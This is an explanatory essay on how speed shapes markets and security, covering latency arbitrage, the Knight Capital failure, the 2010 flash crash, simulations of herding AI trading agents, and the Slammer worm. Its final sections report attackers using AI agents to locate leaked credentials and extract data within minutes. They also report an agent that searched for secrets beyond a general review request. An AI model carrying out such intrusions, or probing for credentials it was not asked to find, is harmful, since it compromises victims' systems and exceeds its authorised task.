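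Another common complaint was that brokers filled customers' orders at stale public prices and kept the difference. But Bartlett and McCrary found that people who accepted a waiting quote gained an average of $0.0002 a share from public prices. If several buyers have just pushed a price up, the next one may still get the old, lower offer. Whoever left the order waiting loses, like the pension fund in the example.

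Tivnan and colleagues reached a less reassuring result for the same companies and an overlapping period. They added up the price differences between the feeds at the moment of each trade and put the cost at $160 million, or about 4 cents per $1,000. They also found that the public feed usually showed the worse price for people accepting quotes, so the two studies disagree about who gains as well as how much. They disagree partly because they measured different things. The $160 million includes every price difference, whether or not a fast trader was there to collect it, while the $14.4 million is the most that such a trader could have collected. Tivnan and colleagues add that the results are hard to compare because the other study reconstructed the faster prices from the public processors' records instead of using the direct feeds.

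The smaller figure is probably the better guide to fast traders' profits, but it leaves out trades at the midpoint, like the one in the example. A British estimate that Aquilina and colleagues cite does cover stale prices in dark pools, and it is also small, at about £4.2 million a year. Bartlett and McCrary warn that their data begin in mid-2015, so stale quotes may have been worth more in the years Lewis wrote about.

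### Simulated markets

Measurements like these can't show how investors would have fared without fast traders. Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, tried to find out with a simulation, which Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) attached to a letter to the American futures regulator. In the simulation, one stock trades on two exchanges. Ordinary investors arrive at random, and each belongs to one exchange. They see prices there immediately but learn about prices on the other exchange only from a delayed NBBO. A single arbitrageur sees prices on both exchanges immediately and reacts without delay.

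In one example, the national best bid and offer (NBBO) is 104 bid and 110 offered when a seller posts an offer at 105 on the first exchange. Before the NBBO updates, a buyer willing to pay 109 arrives at the second exchange. The best public offer still appears to be 110, so the buyer's order waits on the second exchange. A faster arbitrageur buys at 105 on the first exchange, sells at 109 on the second and keeps the difference of 4. If the NBBO had been up to date, the buyer and seller would have traded with each other.

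The arbitrageur took money from investors and also reduced the total gains from trade, even counting his profits. Wah and colleagues attribute this to continuous trading, which matches any two compatible orders immediately, even if one of the parties could soon have made a much better match. Splitting the market in two happens to prevent some of these hasty trades, and the arbitrageur brings them back.

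The investors in this model were very crude, choosing their prices at random within a range and trading only once. A larger version from 2016 let them trade repeatedly and choose better strategies, and the arbitrageur still did harm in that version. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*. The published description left out details they needed, and they could match the general pattern of results only after consulting code that the original researchers had released with a later paper.

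They also found that many of the conclusions depended on one modelling choice, the "greedy strategy", which lets an investor accept a good enough price immediately instead of holding out for a better one. Under a different reading of this rule, splitting the market between two exchanges made trades faster in every experiment and left investors better off in most. An earlier replication of the 2013 model had also produced different results with a different investor strategy. The simulations show how a look-ahead window could harm everyone together, but they are weak evidence that it does so in real markets. The SEC has said that such models aren't yet mature enough to guide its policy.

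### A delay for everyone

A trading firm that slows down on its own loses to its rivals, but an exchange can slow down everyone who trades there. IEX, an American exchange that opened in 2016, delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds. If the pension fund's order had been on IEX, then during the delay IEX would have detected the new bid and moved the fund's order to $10.03, so the fast trader could not have bought at the old price of $10.01.

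Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, object that IEX's delay protects only hidden orders whose prices IEX updates itself. A firm that displays an ordinary offer at a fixed price has to send its own cancellation, which is held up by the same 350 microseconds as the orders it is racing against, so the firm is no better protected than on an exchange without the delay.

The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a delay that would have given traders time to cancel outdated quotes before faster traders could take them. The delay applied to orders that take a quote but not to those that post or cancel one. Citadel, a large trading firm, complained that this discriminated against anyone who mainly takes quotes. The complaint has some merit, since a firm that can always withdraw its offer in time may display prices it doesn't intend to honour. The exchange eventually dropped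 the proposal, and the NYSE bought the exchange.

Fast traders can also predict a price change before it is complete. The best offer for a share often appears on several exchanges at once, and buyers use it up on one exchange after another. Someone who sees it disappear from the first few can guess that it will soon disappear from the rest. IEX admits that such guesses can come several milliseconds early, so its delay is too short to stop them. It therefore built its own model to predict these moments and hold back vulnerable orders. IEX says the model's warning is on for little more than five seconds a day for each share, but about a third of all orders seeking an immediate trade arrive in those seconds. These figures come from a company advertising its product, though they fit the finding that trades cluster around price changes.

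### Auctions instead of races

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015. In their frequent batch auctions, the exchange collects orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price instead of handling them one at a time.

Suppose a firm has offered 1,000 shares at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.03. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest buyer gets them for $10.01. In a batch auction, the firm has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it fails to, several fast traders will want the shares and will have to outbid each other, because arriving first no longer helps. Their bids push the price towards $10.03, so the seller receives most of the money that the fastest buyer would have made.

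Speed still helps a little in these auctions, because news may break just before an interval ends. With intervals of a tenth of a second, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than another can exploit this only in the last 100 microseconds, a thousandth of the interval. The more serious drawback is that everyone has to wait, including people with good reasons to trade immediately. Wah and colleagues argue that investors would hardly notice even a one-second interval, and that a range of intervals would work. But they didn't know enough about the benefits and drawbacks to recommend making the auctions compulsory.

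Exchanges have shown little interest in ending the races for speed, and Budish and colleagues think this is because the exchanges profit from them. They estimate that the big American exchange groups earned about $1 billion in 2018 from direct feeds, co-location and similar services, but only about $200 million a year from fees on ordinary trading. An exchange that made speed unimportant would lose the best customers for its most profitable products. If Budish and colleagues are right, competition between exchanges won't end the races, even if investors would be better off without them.

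### The SEC's proposal of June 2026

The NBBO matters so much partly because of Rule 611, the order protection rule, which the SEC adopted in 2005 by three votes to two. It forbids an exchange or dealer from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026) gives the example of a sell order displayed at $29.99. Another exchange may not complete a sale at $30.00 while the cheaper offer is still available. Paul Atkins, who voted against the rule, now chairs the SEC.

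On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the Order Protection Rule and Rule 610(e), which restricts quotes that match or cross the prices on other exchanges. The public had until 17 August to comment, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). The Order Protection Rule seems to have remained in force through the autumn, and Borrill still described the plan as a proposal in late November. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that changes could come in early 2027. Gayed's investment newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026), attributed a similar forecast to a senior SEC official.

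Abolishing the rule would not stop faster traders from seeing prices before slower ones, because prices would still take time to travel and dark pools could still use the public midpoint. Brokers would still need to compare exchanges because they have a separate duty to get customers the best execution they can. Abolishing the rule might make experiments such as batch auctions easier, since Wah and colleagues named the rules on where brokers must send orders as one obstacle to them.

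### Intruders who slow their victims down

A trader can create a look-ahead window by buying faster equipment. In theory, an intruder could create one by slowing someone else down. If he broke into the dark pool's network and delayed its price feed by another two milliseconds, he could trade against the pension fund with ordinary equipment. This would be a security compromise, even though every program in the dark pool would be working correctly on the prices it received. It is also what Boyd meant by lengthening an opponent's loop.

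The idea of delaying market data and trades dates back to at least January 2011. That month, in *Attacking High-Frequency Trading Networks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed a claim by the company cPacket that it had shown how to delay them by several microseconds, too little for monitoring equipment to detect. Schneier found it hard to tell how real the threat was, but guessed that traders were already trying similar things.

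An attack on a large hedge fund, reported by the American news channel CNBC in June 2014, should not count as evidence because the source withdrew its claim. The source, the security company BAE Systems Applied Intelligence, had said that intruders delayed the fund's orders by between a few hundred microseconds and a few milliseconds and copied details of its trades. It would not name the fund. In its *Correction* (2014), dated 2 July, the company apologised and said that it had wrongly presented an "illustrative scenario" as the experience of a client. Older articles that repeat the story are still easy to find.

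The remaining case comes from a conference remark by Daniel Romanelli, of the consultancy Delta Risk, quoted in WatersTechnology's *Options Panelists*. He said that an automated share-trading firm had occasionally run a few milliseconds slow over three months, and that it turned out to have been hacked by someone who was trading against it during the delays. Romanelli didn't name the firm or describe the evidence. He said that most firms keep such attacks to themselves, which would explain the lack of better-documented cases, but there may also be none to document.

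His account of why the attack went unnoticed is believable in any case. When a trading program slows down, the firm asks its programmers and analysts about it before it asks its security staff. Delays of this size also occur without an intruder. Bartlett and McCrary found that more than 2 per cent of the quotes from two of the smaller exchanges took over 10 milliseconds to get through the public processors. A firm could check its own feeds by comparing the exchange's timestamp on each price with the time the price arrived, unless the intruder had also tampered with the clock.

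## Trading failures that outran their supervisors

A slower trader usually loses only a few dollars to a look-ahead window. Trading programs have done far more harm by acting quickly on bad instructions or false information while their supervisors were still trying to understand what was happening.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, its software made trades that no customer had requested. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

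The trouble was in a program called SMARS, which broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old part of SMARS, called Power Peg, used a counter of the shares traded to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter elsewhere in SMARS, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. It would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as it stayed switched off.

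In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The programmers meant to replace Power Peg with new code. They also reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days from 27 July, Knight's technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician missed the last of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. Installing the code gradually probably gave no protection, because no orders for the scheme would arrive until it began.

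The first warning came at 8:01 on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. Some early orders had reached SMARS, and an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. To understand the warning, a reader would also have had to recognise Power Peg, a feature the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

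When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after each customer's order was complete. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in one of the firm's internal accounts, but they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. The account collected leftover trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and its figures became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

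Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault, but Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is a sensible first response to many faults. But the older version was the dangerous one, and because orders carrying the flag were still coming in, Power Peg started running on those servers too.

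By the end, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, roughly 7 per cent of their combined value. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

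Knight had also had a warning from a smaller loss. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using weekend test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders for different reasons. After the 2012 losses it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange.

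### The false report of an attack on the White House

Trading programs can also do harm when they work properly but act on false information. Shortly after 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. Within about three minutes, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 1 per cent, cutting their combined market value by roughly $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

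The $136 billion figure is the change in price multiplied by the number of existing shares. Most of those shares didn't change hands, so nobody lost that amount. The real losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and whoever bought from them made a corresponding gain. Some of the sellers may have left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if a price falls to a chosen level.

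This was a compromise rather than a failure, because an adversary controlled one of the market's inputs. The intruders took over an account that traders trusted, and trading firms' own programs and staff traded on what it posted, so the intruders didn't need to enter any firm's network.

It is less clear how much of the fall programs caused. Some firms used software that scanned news and social media for alarming words, and other programs would have sold because prices were falling. But two or three minutes is long enough for a person to read one sentence and sell. Hoaxes moved prices before trading was so automated. In 2000, a fake press release erased $2.2 billion of the market value of Emulex, an American maker of networking equipment, in 16 minutes (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). Automation may have made such reactions faster, but the two cases can't show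 by how much, since one involved a single company and the other the whole market.

Selling before checking can also be a reasonable choice. Suppose a trader thinks that a true report would push prices down by another 5 per cent, while selling on a false one and buying back later would cost him 0.5 per cent. If p is the probability that the report is true, selling at once pays when

p × 5 > (1 − p) × 0.5

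which means when p is more than about 9 per cent. He should sell even if he thinks the report is probably a hoax, because by the time he has checked it the price will have moved. A program with the same estimates would make the same choice sooner. The trader's sale then lowers the price for everyone else, and some of them will take the lower price as a sign that the report is true.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

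American share prices were already down on 6 May 2010 because of the Greek debt crisis. At about 2:40 in the afternoon they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. This flash crash started without a hoax or a broken program. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

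The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500. The value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary and a *New York Times* article, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas.

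The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the market over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly it filled the order. The company had made a sale of this size before, using a mix of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time. That earlier sale took more than five hours to get through its first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

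The 9 per cent rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. This often works, but fast traders can produce heavy trading by selling the same contracts to one another. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading altogether, and that everyone else would trade B contracts a minute anyway. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

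S(next) = 0.09 × (B + mS)

When m is below about 11, the program's sales settle at a steady rate. Above that, 0.09m is greater than 1, so the trading caused by the program's own sales makes it sell more each minute than the last.

The real program probably sold more slowly than its rule required. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's total, so the total was around 420,000. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, but the program sold only about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. The regulators' staffs found that it did sell faster as trading increased, so the feedback was real, though weaker than the rule alone would suggest.

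High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and together built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand between them, so from 2:41 to 2:44 they sold about 2,000 while the program was also selling. The price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares in New York at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

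With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators' staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. The high volume was a misleading sign of the market's health, because the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their value that morning. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

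The last part of the fall was faster still. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the Senate that the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. Stop-loss orders accounted for the last six points, which took five milliseconds. Each of these orders lowered the price, bringing the next closer to its trigger.

### The five-second pause

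At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME had set it to do this whenever a chain of stop-loss orders threatened to move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could still add, change or cancel orders. Trading then resumed with an auction, which matched the waiting orders at a single price. The E-mini steadied and soon began to rise, gaining 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

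CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to supply the missing orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. Nobody could have worked out the cause of the crash in five seconds, but traders only needed to see that the price was low and place an order before it moved again.

The sell program continued unaffected until about 2:51. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, more than twice as fast as it had sold the first 35,000, yet the price rose. The buyers' return evidently mattered more than the speed of the selling. A single case can't prove that the pause brought them back, because a 5 per cent price drop attracts buyers by itself.

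### How firms' own pauses made things worse

While the E-mini recovered, many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation, and the crash in the futures triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Traders then had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real, how much they had lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

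Each firm acted prudently by waiting, but together they left the market with hardly any buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because nearly ten times as many orders as usual were coming in. Orders to sell at any price then reached "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny that firms posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. A few buyers similarly paid up to $100,000 a share.

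Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled all of them after the market closed. Most prices had returned to normal by about three o'clock, once people had checked their data and systems.

The exchange's pause and the firms' pauses had opposite effects. The exchange stopped both buying and selling and collected new orders until trading resumed. When a firm paused its own system, the market carried on without that firm's orders, so prices could fall further and trigger another firm's pause.

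### Who caused the flash crash

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 per cent of those traded that day. But this judges the market by its volume, the same mistake that was built into the program. Much of the day's trading came from firms that resold contracts within minutes of buying them. In the 13 minutes of the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought, so other traders had to hold the difference.

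High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In a 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these traders contributed to it but did not cause it. The researchers had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They classed 16 accounts that traded constantly but held little as high-frequency traders, and 179 similar but less active accounts as market makers.

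They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it stayed the same. Market makers bought as prices fell and sold as they rose. The high-frequency traders' pattern barely changed during the crash. Their combined holdings also stayed below about 4,000 contracts, as on other days, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

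When a price is about to change, high-frequency traders often take the last few contracts at the old price before slower traders can. This is usually almost harmless, because in a calm market it brings the change forward by only a few milliseconds. When prices are already falling, it uses up the remaining buyers sooner and pushes the price down to the next level. High-frequency traders added to the crash in this way. Market makers, by contrast, held what they had bought early in the crash until after the pause.

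The final version of *The Flash Crash*, published in 2017, reports that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell, but it no longer claims to show causation. This caution is wise, because people can help to cause an accident without changing their behaviour, as when a driver keeps to his usual speed on an icy road. Other researchers can't easily check the results, because the records are confidential and the CFTC later closed them to academics.

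Another suspect in the flash crash emerged in 2015, when American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it seem that there were more sellers than there were. The next year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as "spoofing". People still dispute how much he contributed to the crash, partly because he had switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest fall. If his orders did help to scare buyers away earlier in the day, the crash was caused partly by manipulation and partly by legitimate programs reacting to one another.

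### Spikes shorter than a human reaction

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it and even trade during it, but many smaller crashes are too brief for that. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2013) is about the 18,520 jumps and drops described a year earlier in *Financial black swans*. A drop counted as a crash if the share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within a second and a half. Upward spikes had to meet the same conditions, with rises instead of falls.

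Johnson and colleagues found that such events were much more common at shorter durations, and that the pattern changed somewhat below one second. They interpreted this change as the point where people can no longer take part and only machines are trading. In their model, programs that act this quickly have few strategies to choose from because they don't have time to process much information. Many programs therefore use the same strategy at once, and the price moves sharply. With more time, traders can use more varied strategies, and their orders are more likely to cancel out.

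Golub, Keane and Poon responded to an earlier version of this work in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined spikes in the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011 and attributed about two-thirds of them to intermarket sweep orders. The sender of a sweep order takes over the exchanges' duty under the order protection rule and meets it by sending orders to the other exchanges at the same time. Each exchange can then fill its part immediately.

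The rule covers only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can trade at many worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain further down the lists on others. Suppose a share last traded at $10.01 and an exchange has buyers for 500 shares at each price from $10.00 down to $9.91. A single sweep order to sell 5,000 shares there lowers the price ten times in a row, by a total of 1 per cent, in a few milliseconds. This meets Johnson and colleagues' definition of a crash, even though there was only one seller.

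The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If crowds of similar programs cause the spikes, no firm can prevent them by checking its own orders. If single orders cause most of them, limiting how far one order can move the price would help a great deal. Golub and colleagues' explanation is simpler and fits the later finding that a shortage of buyers and sellers matters more than speed, but it leaves about a third of the spikes in their sample unexplained.

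### Would AI trading agents move together?

The programs in the flash crash followed different rules, and the harm came from how those rules interacted. With AI trading agents, the worry is instead that thousands of them might do the same thing because they rely on the same few models and read the same news.

The European Central Bank published a simulation of this in 2026 with two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. It keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates the score after every attempt:

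new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best next score − old score)

α sets how much the program learns from one attempt, and γ sets how much it values later rewards. The second kind of agent used language models, which choose by reasoning in words. The Q-learning agents coordinated in a way that resembled a run, in which investors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. The language-model agents varied more in their behaviour.

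Q-learning could lead to a run. If staying invested is costly when many others leave, a few early rounds with many departures will lower every agent's score for staying. More agents then leave in the next round, which lowers the score again. No agent has to communicate with another or intend to cause a run. The language models' variety makes a simultaneous exit less likely but also makes their behaviour harder to predict from a test.

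Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, found much more agreement among language models. They gave a trading position to three models, made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and showed them a fake headline. All three models sold everything, and did so again after reading the press release from the Emulex hoax. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made decisions like these. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and the orders all arrived in the same round of decisions. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large shares didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a headline.

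They also simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, without a hoax. Prices fell by 9.2 per cent, or by 17.3 per cent when they added 400 agents based on a model that sells as prices fall. The 9.2 per cent fall roughly matches the total decline on 6 May 2010 from the previous day's close, but only a little over half of that decline was sudden.

This doesn't show how likely such a crash is. The agents deepened it by selling into a falling market, and agents that bought cheap shares would have made it shallower. The effect also depends on how much of the market the agents own, so the number 400 means little by itself. Four hundred small accounts could all sell Apple shares at once without anyone noticing, but they could do real damage by selling shares in a small company whose stock rarely trades.

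The disagreement with the European Central Bank may be smaller than it looks. A headline about a disaster gives every agent the same strong reason to sell, whereas an agent guessing whether others will withdraw their money has no clear signal to follow. Language models might act alike in the first situation and differently in the second. If so, the danger would be greatest just after surprising news, when people have the least time to check whether the news is true.

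Other work that Wang and Saxena cite also suggests that many agents can amount to very few independent opinions. In one study, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what this implies. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation ρ, then n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. With that correlation, 400 would be worth less than 1.5, and no number of them could be worth more. Forecasters aren't traders, and agents with different instructions or data would be less alike. But adding more agents of the same kind would bring very little of the variety that a market needs in order to have buyers when others want to sell.

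### The Bank of England's warnings

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models and data could end up with similar positions and react to trouble in the same way. It also considered the possibility that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to cause it. Wang and Saxena report that in mid-2026 the Bank warned publicly that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

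The Bank also found, in April 2026, that this kind of use was not yet large enough to endanger the financial system as a whole. Its warnings concern what could happen if use grows, so they are not evidence that AI agents are already destabilising markets.

Some traders doubt, with good reason, that the danger is as great as the warnings suggest. Language models usually take seconds to reach a decision, which is far too slow to compete with high-frequency firms. Professional firms also have a strong incentive to differ from their rivals, since a strategy that everyone uses soon stops making money. And markets have coped with human investors copying one another for centuries.

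These points apply less well to ordinary customers who use an agent without modifying it. They have no special strategy to protect, and many of them may choose the same popular model. According to Wang and Saxena, the trading platform Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts run by agents by September 2026. The agents' slowness offers little protection either. If thousands of agents take ten seconds to read the same headline and then all sell, a supervisor gets at most ten seconds' warning.

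The number of accounts is a poor measure of the risk without knowing how much money they hold and which models they use. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among AI trading agents. A broker could answer part of this from its own records by counting how often its customers' agents trade the same share in the same direction within the same minute. Detecting the same pattern across several brokers would require combining their records.

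## Intrusions that finish before a defender responds

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to look for the fault while it was still doing harm. Network defenders often have less time, because an intrusion can be over before anyone reads the first alert. An early case was the Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that copied itself between computers without human help.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and began to spread shortly before 5:30 a.m. Greenwich time on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. The researchers counted 74,856 infected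 addresses in the first half-hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's code prevented their monitors from detecting some infected machines.

Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to addresses chosen at random, whether or not there was anything vulnerable there. The internet had 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. If V of them belong to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tries s addresses a second, then each one finds new victims at the rate

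K = sV/2^32

Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, K is about 0.07, which means each infected machine found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Each victim immediately started searching too, so the number of new infections each second was proportional to the number of machines already infected, and growth was exponential. The doubling time is 0.693/K, or about ten seconds. The published figure is 8.5 seconds, and using the true number of vulnerable machines would bring the estimate closer to it.

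Moore and colleagues also estimate that each infected machine at first found about seven victims a minute, which would mean a doubling time of six seconds. Their figure of 8.5 seconds may therefore be a little too long, but the difference would not have helped a defender.

A worm that searches at random slows down as it runs out of targets, because more and more of its copies reach machines that it has already infected. If I is the number infected so far, the number of new infections each second is

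KI(1 − I/V)

Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of a worm's successful hits reach machines that already have it. Slammer's own traffic also slowed its spread. After about three minutes, its copies were together trying 55 million addresses a second, and many networks could carry no more. At the early rate, 75,000 infected machines would have tried 300 million a second. Without either limit, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

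Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocks relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before the first block. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

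An earlier worm, Code Red, left people more time to respond. It infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubling every 37 minutes. At that rate, the worm would take about 11 hours to spread from one machine to 359,000.

Slammer did its damage by overloading networks, and carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later version of the analysis, describes failures in emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and in some of Bank of America's cash machines. The attack could have been worse if Slammer had stopped searching after ten minutes, because defenders might have needed hours or days just to identify it and might never have found many of the infected machines.

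The formula for K also shows that being less common gives software only limited protection. If 20,000 machines were vulnerable instead of 75,000, infections by a worm that scanned as fast as Slammer would double about every 32 seconds, which is still far too fast for people to organise a response.

### Attackers used to need time as well

Slammer could spread so quickly because it repeated one simple action. An intruder who wants a particular company's files has to look around, interpret what he finds, choose the next step and try something else when it fails. Until recently a person did most of this, which slowed the attacker down. An AI agent can now do it without him, so the attacker's decision loop, in Boyd's terms, has become shorter while the defender's has stayed the same.

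The security company Palo Alto Networks says it dealt with an attacker who used an AI model to break into a company's network in under ten hours. It estimates that the same work would have taken several people around two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. The two-week figure is only an estimate, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks.

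Agents are particularly quick at finding things people have overlooked. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked passwords and keys. Its researchers hid nine such credentials in a simulated code repository. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions asked only for a general security review. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test did not measure how quickly it could have stolen data with them.

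### Five minutes and seven minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who used agents to find application credentials in public code and then act inside the organisations that owned the credentials. In one case, an agent started searching and five minutes later began extracting data from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes was not the average across the incidents Microsoft studied.

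According to Help Net Security, when one batch of its requests failed, the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later. In that time, an analyst might have opened the alert about the failed requests.

The defenders had less than five minutes, because the agent spent the first part of that time searching a public website, where the victim couldn't see it. They could have detected it only after it signed in. A team that kept to the 1-10-60 rule would still have been investigating when the data was stolen. Removing the intruder afterwards would have prevented further theft, but the victim would also have needed to replace every stolen password and key, since each might give access to another system.

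Accounts of the case differ about the software involved, though the difference doesn't affect the timing. Help Net Security links the case to ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program that attackers have adopted. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it to AI agents in general and did not name ARTEX.

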